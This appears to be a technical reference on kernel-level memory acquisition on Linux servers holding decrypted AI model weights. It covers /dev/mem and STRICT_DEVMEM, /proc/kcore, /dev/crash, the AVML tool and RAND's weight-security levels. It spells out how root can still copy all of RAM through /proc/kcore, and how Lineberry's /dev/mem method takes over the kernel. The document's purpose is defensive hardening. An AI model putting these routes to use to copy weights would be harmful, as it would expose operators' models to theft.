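# Kernel-level physical memory acquisition on hosts holding decrypted model weights

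## Root, the kernel and physical memory on a host that runs a model

Physical memory acquisition means copying everything in a computer's RAM to a file or over a network. RAM holds running programs and their data, and loses them when the power goes off. Forensic investigators adopted the technique because much of what they look for on a compromised machine is never written to disk, such as encryption keys, open network connections and malicious code that exists only in memory. A full copy includes the data of the operating system and of every running program, whoever owns it.

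That completeness worries companies that run large AI models. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. According to *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the American research organisation RAND (2024), a thief would want them above anything else because they condense the computing power, training data and research that went into the model, and because someone who has them needs only computing power and the model's architecture to use it without limits or monitoring. RAND cites estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It puts the computing power needed to use a stolen model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words), and a thief might work out the architecture from the structure of the weights.

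Most servers that run such models use Linux. Its administrator account, root, has had several ways to copy all of RAM through the kernel, the core of the operating system. Kernel developers have since closed or narrowed most of them. To understand what each restriction achieves, the reader needs to know how Linux arranges memory and what root can do by itself.

### Pages, translation and the direct map

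Each running program, or process, has its own range of virtual addresses, which the processor translates into physical addresses every time the program accesses memory. The processor translates addresses in fixed blocks called pages, normally 4,096 bytes each on the x86 processors common in servers. The kernel keeps a set of page tables for each process, which record the physical page that each virtual page maps to. Two processes can therefore use the same virtual address and reach different bytes. A process has no address for a physical page unless an entry in its tables leads there, which keeps one program out of another's memory.

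This arrangement would not work if programs could edit their own page tables, so the processor has at least two modes. Ordinary programs run in user mode, where the processor blocks instructions that change address translation. The kernel runs in kernel mode, which allows those instructions. To open a file or get more memory, a program makes a system call. The processor then switches to kernel mode at an entry point the kernel set in advance. The kernel checks the request, carries it out or refuses it, and returns control to the program.

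The kernel also works with virtual addresses, but its job requires it to reach any page at short notice. Linux therefore maintains a region of the kernel's address space in which nearly all RAM appears in order, from the lowest physical address to the highest. This region is the direct map, and the arithmetic is a single addition:

virtual address = physical address + base of the direct map

In the memory map that the Linux kernel documentation gives for 64-bit x86 machines, the region is 64 terabytes long and begins by default at the hexadecimal address `ffff888000000000`. (Newer server processors can use a larger layout with a different base. The sum is the same.)

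Suppose a model server keeps one weight at virtual address `00007f3a20000010`. Pages are 4,096 bytes, so the last three hexadecimal digits, `010`, give the weight's position within its page, byte 16. If the page tables map this page to the physical page that starts at `140000000`, exactly five gibibytes into RAM, the weight's physical address is `140000010`. Adding the direct map's base gives `ffff888140000010`, where the kernel can read the same weight without using the model server's page tables. The processor would stop the model server from reading that address, because the kernel marks the direct map as off limits to user mode.

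An older edition of the documentation, hosted by the French company Ac6, describes a build option that shifts the direct map's base by a random amount early in each boot. This makes the base hard to guess from outside, but code already in kernel mode can read it from a kernel variable. According to the same edition, the direct map runs up to the highest memory address, so it can include gaps that belong to hardware devices. Copying only RAM therefore also requires the kernel's list of which physical ranges are ordinary memory, which it labels System RAM.

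### Where encryption stops

Encryption protects weights at rest on a disk and in transit over a network. But processors and graphics chips cannot compute on encrypted weights fast enough to make a large model usable, so the server has to obtain the key and decrypt the weights before it can answer a query. From then on, the secrecy of the weights depends on who can read the server's memory, which often holds the key as well.

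Most of the computing happens on GPUs, which have their own memory (covered in the section on imaging large servers), but some or all of the plaintext weights usually enter host RAM too. Weights pass through load buffers on their way from storage to the GPU. Linux may also cache recently read files in spare RAM, in plaintext if the disk layer does the decrypting. Some operators "offload" layers of a model to host RAM when GPU memory runs short. A freed buffer commonly keeps its old contents until the kernel reuses the page.

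RAND's list of 38 ways to steal weights includes additional, less secure copies of sensitive data. That category is broader than RAM, but it fits decrypted weights held there. A company can guard the encrypted file carefully and still have a plaintext copy in a cache that its security team doesn't think of as storage.

### An ordinary user, root, and code in kernel mode

Reporters often write that an attacker "took control" of a server. The phrase covers at least three situations, which differ greatly in what the attacker can read.

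An ordinary user account can run programs and open the files its permissions allow. It can read the memory of its own processes but very little other memory, and the interfaces to physical memory have long been closed to it. However, the model server usually runs under an ordinary account, and an intruder who takes over that account can reach the weights without root or access to physical memory.

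Root is the administrator account. It can read nearly every file, stop or inspect other users' processes, change system settings and, on a machine with default settings, load new code into the kernel. But root's programs run in user mode like everyone else's, so they cannot read an arbitrary physical page directly and must make a system call. For much of Linux's history the kernel granted root almost any request, and many administrators still treat root and the kernel as the same thing. There is a security boundary between them only if the kernel refuses some of root's requests.

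Code running in kernel mode faces no such boundary. It can read the direct map with ordinary instructions, rewrite page tables, and turn off the kernel's checks on root. Only something beneath the kernel can restrict it, such as a hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines) or a processor that encrypts memory so that its own host can't read it.

The restrictions in this reference are meant to limit root. They add little protection against ordinary users, whom older permission checks already stop, and they cannot restrict code already running in kernel mode. Their value therefore depends on how hard it is to get from root into the kernel. Root may be able to do this legitimately by loading a kernel module, unless the machine requires signed modules, a check that works best with Secure Boot. If root cannot load a module this way, an intruder needs a flaw in the kernel. RAND lists privilege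 escalation among its 38 attack vectors and treats the discovery of zero-days (unpatched flaws) as routine for well-funded attackers.

Root can often get the weights without reading physical memory. It may be able to open the decrypted file, inspect the model server's process, or fetch the key the way the server does. Blocking physical memory access alone leaves these routes open. The restriction is still worth having, because the other routes pass through interfaces that a defender can narrow and log one at a time, and an attacker who could copy all of RAM would bypass those controls.

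### Reading one process and reading all of RAM

A debugger, by contrast, reads a single process through that process's own virtual addresses. Its user must know which process to read and pass the kernel's permission check for it. The data then arrives in the order the program laid it out, so a large array of weights comes out as one continuous stretch. Data outside the process can't be read this way.

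Copying physical memory does not require knowing which process holds the weights, what name it runs under, or whether it has already exited and left its pages behind. Containers do not change this. A container is a group of ordinary processes to which the kernel shows a restricted view of files, network and other processes, and every container on a host shares the same kernel and RAM. If two customers' models run in separate containers on one server, a single copy of its memory includes both models. Root inside a virtual machine can copy at most the memory assigned to that machine, but root on the host can ordinarily copy the memory of every virtual machine on it. For this reason, "root" here means root on the host. Root inside a container is often much weaker, because the software that sets up containers usually removes several of its powers.

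Copying all of physical memory creates two problems. Pages that are adjacent in a process's address space may be anywhere in RAM, so one gibibyte of weights can be spread over 262,144 separate 4 KiB pages. An analyst has to put them back in order using the page tables, which are also in the copy. The machine also keeps running during the copy, and what it writes to memory may be inconsistent with what the tool has already saved. Both problems are worse on a server with terabytes of RAM.

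### RAND's security levels and the reports of December 2026

RAND's report also introduced the scale that most discussions of weight security now use. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the strength of the attacker that a system should be able to stop. Each level includes the measures of the ones below it.

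| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Selected measures for the weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Best-effort encryption, at least 128-bit, in storage and over untrusted networks |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks of moderate effort | 256-bit encryption in storage, keys in a key management system, no plaintext over public or unencrypted channels |
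| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Staff reach the weights only through software that makes copying difficult; two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Confidential computing where available; hardware limits on outgoing data; four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Complete network isolation except for production use; eight independent layers |

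Protection for weights in use, meaning while they are decrypted in memory, first appears in the table at SL4. A host can therefore meet the encryption requirements of the first three levels and still hold plaintext weights in RAM that its kernel can read. Confidential computing is RAND's term for hardware that shields a program's memory from the rest of the machine. The experts agreed overwhelmingly that it is important, but in mid-2024 RAND judged it not yet ready for production. SL3 is meant to stop insiders, and the insiders of most concern here are administrators with root. A host without confidential computing relies heavily on the kernel's restrictions on root to stop them.

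A thief also has to get the copy of RAM out of the building before it is useful. RAND's SL4 includes hardware that limits all outgoing data per year to a small share of the weights' size, with 5 percent as the example. At that rate, it would take twenty years to get a full set of weights out. RAND's experts disagreed about this measure more than most. Some called it very useful, while others called it ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. They also disagreed about the upper levels in general. A few thought SL3 would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible. A first revision of an *SL5 Standard for AI Security* followed in May 2026, and in July RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) applied the same approach to research know-how.

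On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were highly vulnerable to state-backed hackers. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) is the fullest secondary account. Two unnamed people familiar with the matter put both companies at or just below RAND's security level 3 (SL-3). Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied the companies' security, said they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems, and Reuters could not independently verify the report.

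Any claim that the companies just reach level 3, or fall just short of it, is therefore an outside judgement. There is better evidence that Anthropic falls short against the strongest attackers, because the company had largely conceded it. According to Faisal, its August risk report described sophisticated insiders and state attackers with novel chains of zero-days as "out of scope" for its current safeguards, and added that no frontier developer meets that bar.

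The rating covers every route to the weights, digital or physical, and none of the published accounts mentions memory acquisition, so the rating does not show that root at either company can copy a server's RAM. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, reports that Rosen proposed isolation from external networks, tighter control of suppliers and less employee access to sensitive information. Mehta adds that such measures could slow the development of the models they protect.

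## /dev/mem and the STRICT_DEVMEM restriction

Linux presents physical memory to root as a file, /dev/mem. Like most files in the /dev directory, it is an entry point to kernel code and holds no data on a disk. The kernel treats each position in the file as a physical address. The model weight in the earlier example had the hexadecimal physical address `140000010`, so a program requests that weight by reading /dev/mem at that position. The kernel finds the byte through the direct map and copies it to the program, regardless of which process the page belongs to.

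The Linux kernel implements /dev/mem in *linux/drivers/char/mem.c*, whose copyright notice begins in 1991, so the interface goes back to the first years of Linux. A program can read /dev/mem to copy bytes, or map it to add physical pages to its own page tables and then use them like its own memory without further system calls. Opening /dev/mem requires CAP_SYS_RAWIO, one of the capabilities into which Linux divides root's authority. On a kernel with no further restriction, a root program with this capability can read all of RAM.

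### Legitimate users, and the end of /dev/kmem

/dev/mem was originally meant for kernel debugging, according to *Malicious Code Injection via /dev/mem* (Lineberry, 2009), a paper for the Black Hat security conference. Other programs came to depend on it. The X server, which draws graphical desktops on Linux, used it to reach video memory and the tables of the BIOS, the firmware of older PCs. DOSEMU, which runs DOS programs, used it to call BIOS routines. Both needed device memory and the BIOS area in the first megabyte, but not the rest of RAM.

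Debuggers did need the rest of memory. The crash utility, which examines the kernel's data structures, could read them from a running machine through /dev/mem. A developer who signs as Willy (2008) also used it to recover important data from memory after a crash.

A companion file, /dev/kmem, used kernel virtual addresses as file offsets instead of physical addresses. Pointers inside the kernel are virtual addresses, so anyone debugging it could follow them without translating them first. This also made the file convenient for attackers, and rootkits (malicious code that hides an intruder's presence) used it heavily.

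In March 2021, David Hildenbrand of Red Hat proposed deleting /dev/kmem. *drivers/char: remove /dev/kmem for good* (Hildenbrand, 2021) reported that every distribution he looked at had already disabled the file, and that only one of the kernel's stock configurations still enabled it. The file did not work on 64-bit ARM, and it failed to recognise pages that the kernel had removed from the direct map, so a read could crash the machine. Hildenbrand suggested /proc/kcore, the subject of the next section, for legitimate debugging. The kernel developers accepted the patch in May 2021.

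### Lineberry's demonstration

Lineberry showed that root can use read and write access to /dev/mem to control the kernel. Using only this file, Lineberry located the kernel's data structures in RAM, altered them, and placed new code where the kernel would run it. Silvio Cesare had earlier developed these techniques for /dev/kmem. Lineberry loaded no kernel module and called the method considerably less noisy than loading one.

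The demonstration covered 32-bit x86 machines, and its details would not carry over to a current server, but the general approach requires only write access to the pages that hold the kernel. The attack starts from root, so it doesn't help an outsider who has not yet broken in, but it removes the boundary between root and kernel mode. A thief who only wants model weights would need only read access to memory.

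### What the check allows

Arjan van de Ven of Intel had proposed restricting /dev/mem by January 2008. That April, van de Ven (2008) gave the reasons for the adopted version in *x86: introduce /dev/mem restrictions with a config option*. The X server needed access to devices and the BIOS area, but permission to open /dev/mem gave it access to everything else too. Apart from programs that read the BIOS area, van de Ven knew of no valid application that used the file on actual memory, and named rootkits among its other popular users. The resulting build option, now called STRICT_DEVMEM, makes the kernel check each page before it grants access.

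On x86 the check took its later form in 2017, when Kees Cook, a kernel security developer at Google, revised it. As Cook's *mm: Tighten x86 /dev/mem with zeroing reads* sets out, the kernel goes through these steps:

1. It looks up whether the page is System RAM.
2. If the page is RAM above the first megabyte, the kernel refuses. A read then fails with the error EPERM ("operation not permitted") and a mapping fails in the same way.
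3. If the page is RAM within the first megabyte, a read succeeds but returns zeros, and the kernel silently discards anything the program writes there.
4. If the page is not RAM, the kernel allows access unless a driver has reserved the range for its exclusive use. Within the first megabyte it ignores such reservations.

The page that holds the weight in the example is page number 1,310,720, which starts five gibibytes into RAM. The exception for the first megabyte covers only pages 0 to 255, so the kernel refuses the read.

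Van de Ven's looser original version returned the real contents of the first megabyte and, because of an off-by-one error, the page after it. The kernel sometimes placed its own data there, and when harmless hardware-listing tools read the area, they triggered a separate memory safety check that could crash the kernel. Cook (2017) sent Torvalds the correction that April in *devmem fix for v4.11-rc7*. The original version also wrote the name of any refused program to the kernel log. The later source has no such message, so administrators who want a record of attempts have to set up auditing separately.

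In 2025, mapping the first megabyte of /dev/mem still exposed real memory. Dan Williams of Intel proposed refusing such mappings. Before replying in *devmem: Block mmap access when read/write access is restricted*, Cook (2025) searched Debian's source code and found many programs that map /dev/mem. A comment in the Debian installer's library says the library maps the file because ordinary reads caused trouble. Cook concluded that the kernel could not simply refuse these mappings.

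The one-megabyte gap hardly matters for weights. At two bytes per weight, it holds about 524,000 of them, or 0.0005 percent of a model with 100 billion. The gap mattered more inside confidential virtual machines, where mapping this memory can conflict with the memory encryption. *x86/devmem: Drop /dev/mem access for confidential guests* (Williams, 2025) therefore proposed that those machines refuse to open /dev/mem. Hansen (2025), an x86 maintainer, approved the patch, reasoning that current uses of the file all have modern alternatives.

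ARM processors have no BIOS area to accommodate, so Pitre's *ARM: implement CONFIG_STRICT_DEVMEM* blocks access through `/dev/mem` to all RAM, including the first megabyte, and to all exclusive device ranges. Programs can still map device control registers outside those ranges. Pitre noted that this effectively disables ordinary reads and writes on `/dev/mem`. Linux later gained a generic version of the check with the same rules, based on the 64-bit ARM code.

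| Physical page | x86, read | x86, mapping | ARM |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAM, first megabyte | Zeros | Real contents | Refused |
| RAM, everywhere else | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| Device range, not exclusive | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed by mapping |
| Device range, exclusive | Refused above the first megabyte | Refused above the first megabyte | Refused |

### Device ranges and leaving the file out

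Few drivers reserve their ranges exclusively, so STRICT_DEVMEM alone leaves most device memory open. In November 2015 Williams proposed a second option, IO_STRICT_DEVMEM, which limits /dev/mem to device ranges that no driver is using. In *restrict /dev/mem to idle io memory ranges*, Williams (2015) was mainly worried about accidents. Some servers had begun to use persistent memory, which keeps its contents without power and can hold a file system, and a stray write through /dev/mem could corrupt it. Cook was surprised that the existing option had ever allowed access to ranges in use. Russell King, who maintained the ARM code, agreed on condition that developers could turn the option off, because inspecting a device's memory directly helps them debug new drivers.

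IO_STRICT_DEVMEM at first blocked only new requests, so a program that had mapped a range before a driver claimed it kept its access. Williams closed this gap in */dev/mem: Revoke mappings when a driver claims the region*. On a GPU server, the option can also protect graphics memory that appears in the physical address map, because that memory counts as a device range and STRICT_DEVMEM protects only host RAM.

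A third option, DEVMEM, controls whether the file exists. The kernel's base configuration for Android leaves it out. A model server that doesn't run old hardware tools could probably do the same, and its administrators would then have no exceptions to track. STRICT_DEVMEM depends on DEVMEM, so a kernel built without STRICT_DEVMEM may have either an unrestricted /dev/mem or no /dev/mem.

### The dispute of November 2008

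The restriction prevented live kernel debugging through /dev/mem, but van de Ven at first thought this would affect nobody. When someone asked in January 2008 for a way to lift the restriction at boot, van de Ven (2008) answered that Fedora and Red Hat Enterprise Linux had included it for five years without complaints. Van de Ven also knew of no tool that debugged the kernel through /dev/mem.

Bernhard Walle of SUSE did know of one, the crash utility. SUSE shipped a single general-purpose kernel to its business customers, who wanted protection in normal use and a debugger when something went wrong. On 16 November, *Turn CONFIG_STRICT_DEVMEM in sysctl dev.mem.restricted* (Walle, 2008) proposed replacing the build option with a setting that root could change on a running machine. Confusingly, setting "restricted" to 1 in the first version lifted the restriction. Walle pointed out that Red Hat,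 which had used the restriction for years, included a separate file in its kernel, /dev/crash, to get around it. Willy supported the idea because rebooting to change kernels would destroy the data that someone wanted to inspect.

Alan Cox, a veteran kernel developer then at Red Hat, opposed the restriction itself. Cox (2008) asked what protection it gave and complained that Walle had given no example. He argued that the existence of /dev/crash showed the option was a waste of time. He considered Walle's new setting worse because it would put the code into every kernel, including those of wireless routers short of memory, whereas builders could leave the old option out entirely. He wanted Walle to turn the restriction off or, better, remove it from Linux.

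The technical argument behind this was that a process with CAP_SYS_RAWIO could bypass the check anyway. When asked how, Cox listed other powers of root, including direct access to hardware ports, raw disk access, firmware loading and module loading. Walle suggested that SELinux or AppArmor, security systems whose rules can restrict even root's programs, could guard both the new setting and module loading. Cox replied that, as far as he could tell, the restriction achieved nothing even with SELinux, and certainly nothing with the rules vendors shipped.

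Van de Ven also rejected Walle's proposal, but in defense of the restriction. He explained that the option existed so that SELinux could give the X server access to its devices without giving it access to all of memory. Cox had warned that a program could direct a device to copy RAM for it, and van de Ven replied that many recent machines had an IOMMU, which limits the physical addresses a device can reach. He said that any of Walle's customers who needed to debug through /dev/mem should build a kernel without the restriction, because people who wanted it would not want a version that one line could turn off.

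H. Peter Anvin (2008), another x86 maintainer, could imagine a compromise in which root could change the setting in only one direction, as with "securelevel" on BSD systems, but he wondered how much sense even that made. It would not have solved Walle's problem if the restriction was already tight when somebody needed the debugger.

### Both positions against a root user who can load modules

Walle and Cox agreed that root could already defeat the check by loading a kernel module, a point Walle conceded in the proposal. Walle concluded that a run-time switch would therefore not reduce security, and Cox concluded that the restriction provided no security. Both conclusions largely hold on a machine where root can load any module. A module can read memory without opening /dev/mem, so STRICT_DEVMEM will not keep a determined root user from the weights.

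The restriction can still make the theft easier to notice. Lineberry's paper, which appeared four months after the dispute, described a way into the kernel that was quieter than loading a module, close to the example Cox had asked for. An intruder who can no longer use that method has to use another, such as loading a module, which administrators can monitor. The benefit is modest and depends on their doing so.

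On a machine that accepts only signed modules, root can no longer load arbitrary code. An open /dev/mem would undo that protection, since Lineberry's method needs no module, so STRICT_DEVMEM provides real security here. Cox's case then depends on the other powers on the list, several of which kernel lockdown later removed, along with /dev/mem itself. Walle's switch would have been a serious weakness on such a machine, because root could have changed one setting and copied all of RAM unless SELinux or AppArmor rules prevented it.

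Cox judged the option correctly for most machines of 2008, but following the advice to delete it would have left a security gap in the stricter systems that came later. Van de Ven's insistence on a build option has held up best, because the later kernel source has no run-time switch that root could use to turn the check off.

### Defaults, from 2008 to the present

Van de Ven first called the option NONPROMISC_DEVMEM and had it on by default, with a help text that described the opposite of what the code did. After a complaint about double negatives, Molnar (2008) applied a patch in July that renamed it STRICT_DEVMEM. The new definition did not turn the option on by default, so x86 kernels built with default settings left all of RAM open to root, even though the help text advised anyone in doubt to enable it. Lineberry asked for a safer default in 2009, and Lindholm (2014) proposed one for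 every processor type that supported the check. When Williams later moved the option into a single shared definition, it was still on by default only for PowerPC and the little-used TILE processors.

On 1 December 2017, Cook argued in *Kconfig: Make STRICT_DEVMEM default-y on x86 and arm64* (2017) that distributions had shipped kernels with the option on for years and that the default should follow. Laura Abbott approved on behalf of Fedora. Will Deacon, who worked on 64-bit ARM, asked whether IO_STRICT_DEVMEM should be on as well. Cook liked the idea but thought there was too little experience with that option, especially given the old hardware that x86 has to support. Torvalds merged the change for STRICT_DEVMEM alone on 30 January 2018, noting in *Merge branch 'core-debug-for-linus'* (2018) that it followed "the distro status quo".

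The new default therefore changed little for servers that ran a distribution's kernel, but it mattered to people who built their own. Other features have since depended on the restriction. In a 2023 discussion of */dev/mem: Do not map unaccepted memory*, a developer explained that virtio-mem, which adds memory to running virtual machines, requires a kernel that either has STRICT_DEVMEM or lacks /dev/mem, and cited Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9 on x86.

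On a current mainstream server, /dev/mem normally exists but does not let root read ordinary RAM. The operator should still check the installed kernel's build configuration, especially if it compiles its own kernels. It should also control which kernels the machine can boot, because root may be able to install one without the restriction and reboot. The reboot clears the old contents of RAM, but the model server then loads the weights again. Secure Boot prevents this as long as the machine trusts no signed kernel that lacks the restriction.

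## /proc/kcore and the AVML acquisition tool

A server that stops root from reading RAM through /dev/mem may still provide nearly all of it through /proc/kcore. The /proc directory holds virtual files, whose contents the kernel generates when a program reads them. /proc/kcore presents the running kernel's memory in the form of a crash dump, so developers can examine a live kernel with an ordinary debugger.

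When a Linux program crashes, the kernel can save its memory in a core file for later study. Core files use ELF (Executable and Linkable Format), the same format as Linux programs. A core file begins with a header and a table of segments. Each table entry gives a range of virtual addresses and the position in the file where that range's contents begin. To show a variable's value, a debugger looks up the variable's address in the table and reads the bytes at the matching position.

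According to Debian's *Kconfig*, a list of build options for /proc, /proc/kcore is meant to be readable by the debugger gdb and cannot be used to change memory. Anderson (2003), in *White Paper*, a manual for the crash utility, writes that running gdb on /proc/kcore was once the only readily available way to look inside a live kernel. This method was of limited use because gdb was designed for user programs and has no information about how the kernel organises its data.

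### How all of RAM gets into a file of kernel addresses

/proc/kcore follows the kernel's virtual addresses. These include the direct map, so the file covers nearly all of RAM, including any decrypted weights there.

The kernel builds the table in *kcore.c*, described here from Debian's copy of the source. On a 64-bit machine, it goes through its list of System RAM ranges and adds a segment for each one, starting at the range's address in the direct map. It also adds segments for the records that describe each page and for the vmalloc area, where the kernel joins scattered pages into continuous ranges for its own use. On some processors, the kernel's code has a separate segment.

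Every RAM segment carries the physical address at which it starts. The pages behind a vmalloc segment are scattered, so the kernel puts a marker value there instead. With the physical addresses in the table, a program can find any byte of RAM in the file:

position in file = segment's position in file + (physical address − segment's first physical address)

The model weight in the earlier example had the physical address `140000010`. If one of the server's RAM ranges starts at `100000000` (four gibibytes), the weight lies `40000010` bytes (one gibibyte plus 16 bytes) into that range's segment. When a program reads that position, the kernel converts it back to `ffff888140000010`, the weight's address in the direct map, and copies the contents.

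The kernel returns zeros for pages such as those that a virtual machine has handed back to its host, those with hardware errors, those that a confidential virtual machine has not yet accepted for use, and those missing from the direct map. An analyst cannot tell these zeros from a page that really was empty. The RAM segments leave out device ranges, so they do not include GPU memory that the kernel lists as belonging to a device.

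The size of `/proc/kcore` does not show how much memory it contains. The Linux man page *proc_kcore(5)* gives the size as RAM plus 4 KiB, but the current source calculates it from the highest kernel address in the table, which can make the file look much larger than the installed memory.

### Why STRICT_DEVMEM leaves the file open

The STRICT_DEVMEM check is part of the /dev/mem driver, and the /proc/kcore code never calls it. In September 2016, Torvalds described the option as a way to stop access to normal RAM through /dev/mem and /dev/kmem.

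That remark came in a discussion of a patch to /proc/kcore. Kernel developers had introduced a check called hardened usercopy, which stops the kernel from copying certain parts of its own memory, including its code, to user programs. The patch would have left the kernel's code out of /proc/kcore. By early 2018, Linux's *fs/proc/kcore.c* instead copied each page to an intermediate buffer first. This bypassed the check, as a comment in the source explained, so debuggers could still read the kernel's code.

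A kernel with STRICT_DEVMEM can therefore refuse to show root a page through /dev/mem but supply the same page through /proc/kcore. Both files require CAP_SYS_RAWIO. STRICT_DEVMEM still helps protect the kernel from alteration, because /proc/kcore is read-only and Lineberry's method of taking control of the kernel needs write access. It does little to keep weights secret, since a thief only has to read them.

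### Schatz's observation of 2018

Forensic investigators were slow to use /proc/kcore. In *Robust Linux memory acquisition with minimal target impact*, Stuettgen and Cohen (2014) held that software could make a complete copy of memory only in system mode, another name for kernel mode. They were right in a narrow sense, since /proc/kcore copies memory in kernel mode, but the kernel already contains the code for this, so the investigator does not have to supply it.

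In a June 2018 post, *How to acquire Linux memory images using without a driver*, the forensics specialist Schatz (blschatz, 2018) explained that investigators could acquire memory from 64-bit x86 Linux without a kernel driver wherever the kernel provided /proc/kcore, as it did by default on Ubuntu and Red Hat. Schatz added that this "appears not widely known". Investigators had come to rely on drivers, he explained, because Windows and macOS had long kept ordinary programs away from raw physical memory. On Linux, many used LiME, a kernel module covered in the next section.

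The kernel source of early 2018 supports the claim. Apart from the file's permissions, the only condition for opening /proc/kcore was CAP_SYS_RAWIO, which root normally has. Anderson's manual seems to disagree, because it describes /proc/kcore on Red Hat Enterprise Linux as too restricted to use as a source of kernel memory. However, the manual covers releases going back to 2003, and Schatz was writing about the systems of 2018.

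The post implies that many administrators may have believed for years that their servers blocked root's access to physical memory, when they blocked only /dev/mem. This mistake is easy to make from the option's name, STRICT_DEVMEM, or from the comment above it in the Linux kernel's *hardening.config*, a set of recommended security options. The comment describes the option as blocking direct access to non-device memory and doesn't mention /proc/kcore, which the same list disables separately.

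### /dev/crash

A third file, /dev/crash, which Walle and Cox argued about in 2008, also gives root a read-only view of physical memory. According to Anderson, the crash utility used it instead of /dev/mem to read live memory in Red Hat Enterprise Linux 4, 5 and 6.

CentOS includes instructions with the crash utility that present the /dev/crash driver as a last resort. The utility can use /dev/mem unless the kernel has STRICT_DEVMEM or hardened usercopy, and /proc/kcore if the file exists and works. If neither is available, an administrator can build the driver as a kernel module, provided the machine has the files needed to build modules for that kernel. Once the module is loaded, the crash utility uses it by default.

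The driver is not part of the standard Linux kernel. Fedora added it to its own kernels with a patch labelling it "Crash Utility memory driver", and distributions based on Red Hat Enterprise Linux often provide it. On other systems, /dev/crash usually exists only if someone has built and loaded the module. Operators who remove /proc/kcore should check whether their vendor's kernel package includes this driver, because vendor modules normally carry a signature the kernel trusts.

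### How AVML works

AVML (Acquire Volatile Memory for Linux) is Microsoft's tool for copying RAM through these three files. Microsoft wrote it in Rust for 64-bit x86 machines and distributes it as a static binary, which includes every library it needs. According to the project's README, hosted on Docs.rs as *AVML (Acquire Volatile Memory for Linux)*, users do not have to know the target's distribution or kernel version in advance or compile anything on it. AVML runs entirely in user mode and loads no kernel module.

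The source code that Docs.rs hosts as *avml 0.18.0* shows how the tool makes a copy:

1. It takes the kernel's list of System RAM ranges.
2. It tries /dev/crash, then /proc/kcore, then /dev/mem. If one fails, it moves on to the next. If all three fail, it reports the reason for each.
3. For /proc/kcore, it reads the segment table and discards segments without a physical address. This loses nothing from RAM, because the pages behind the vmalloc area also appear in the direct map.
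4. It copies the parts of each RAM range that the remaining segments cover and skips any gaps.
5. It writes the result in LiME's file format, which common analysis tools can read, or in a compressed version of it.

One of AVML's own tests shows how it matches the RAM list against the segments in /proc/kcore. The list contains a range from 400 to 900, and the segments cover 100 to 500 and 600 to 1,000. AVML copies 400 to 500 and 600 to 900, and leaves out the addresses between them.

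AVML tries its sources in a different order when it sends its output straight to another program. It cannot restart after sending part of the data, so it checks in advance which files it can open and prefers /proc/kcore. If the user sets a disk space limit, AVML estimates the image size before it starts. If the estimate exceeds the limit, it stops without trying another source, because the image would be just as large.

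| Source | What it provides | Where root can use it | What closes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| /dev/crash | Physical memory, one page at a time, read-only | Often on Red Hat-based systems, rarely elsewhere | Leaving out the driver and preventing root from loading it |
| /proc/kcore | An ELF core file that includes the direct map | Kernels built with PROC_KCORE | Building without that option, or lockdown's confidentiality mode |
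| /dev/mem | Physical memory by address | Kernels built without STRICT_DEVMEM | STRICT_DEVMEM, or leaving out the file |

AVML cannot use /dev/mem on a current server with STRICT_DEVMEM, so outside the Red Hat family it depends almost entirely on /proc/kcore. Microsoft's list of tested systems runs from Ubuntu 12.04 and Red Hat Enterprise Linux 6.7 to Ubuntu 22.04, Debian 12 and Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9.0. The list is good evidence that one binary works across many kernels, but it does not include the machines' security settings.

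AVML can still copy memory under kernel lockdown's integrity mode. Howells (2019), in *lockdown*, the kernel change that added the restriction, closed /proc/kcore only in confidentiality mode. In a speed comparison, Oliveri, Cavenati and colleagues (2026) ran AVML on a physical Ubuntu 24.04 machine with Secure Boot and integrity mode turned on, and it made a full copy. Their paper, *LEMON*, which introduces a competing tool, is therefore too broad in calling AVML "no longer viable" on hardened Linux systems, as is Microsoft's README in warning that AVML cannot work under lockdown at all. *LEMON*'s claim does hold for kernels built without /proc/kcore, which include those of most Android phones.

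### What cloud responders needed

An investigator with physical access to a server can capture its memory in several ways, and the owner of a hypervisor can pause a virtual machine and save its RAM from outside. Public cloud customers often had neither option. In a Black Hat conference paper, *Hardening AWS Environments And Automating Incident Response For AWS Compromises*, Krug (2016) explained that responders on Amazon's cloud could not reach the physical servers or take a full snapshot of a virtual machine's memory, so they had to run the acquisition software inside the compromised machine.

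Using a kernel module takes preparation because the module has to match the target's kernel, and a company may run many kernel versions at once. AWS has published an automated workflow solely to build such modules for its customers' machines. Microsoft Research ran into the same difficulty with Project Freta, a free service that searches memory snapshots of Linux machines for rootkits. Security Affairs' *Project Freta, a free service that allows finding malware in OS memory* quotes Microsoft Research as complaining that no commercial cloud let customers audit the memory of thousands of virtual machines without intrusive tools and advance preparation.

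AVML removes most of the preparation. A responder can copy the same file to any of the machines and run it as root. The tool can upload the image to Azure's storage service or another web address, and it retries Azure uploads if the connection fails. Microsoft's instructions also cover running it through Azure's virtual machine extensions, which lets a responder start it from the cloud account without logging in to the machine.

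### What this means for a host that holds weights

AVML opens files that the kernel provides for debugging, using privileges that root already has, and does not exploit a flaw. An intruder with root can make the same copy in the same way, and the kernel cannot distinguish the intruder from an incident responder. A company that keeps /proc/kcore available for emergencies therefore also leaves it available to intruders with root.

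Anyone whose cloud account can install extensions on a model server can run code there as root, even without a login on the server. Cloud account permissions therefore need the same care as root passwords.

A responder's memory image of a model server can contain complete plaintext weights and the keys to decrypt the stored ones. If the responder uploads it to a general-purpose storage account, the weights are only as safe as that account. The image also bypasses the copy-resistant software that RAND's SL3 calls for. Operators should decide before an incident where such images may go and who may open them, and should treat sending one to an outside analysis service as sending out the weights.

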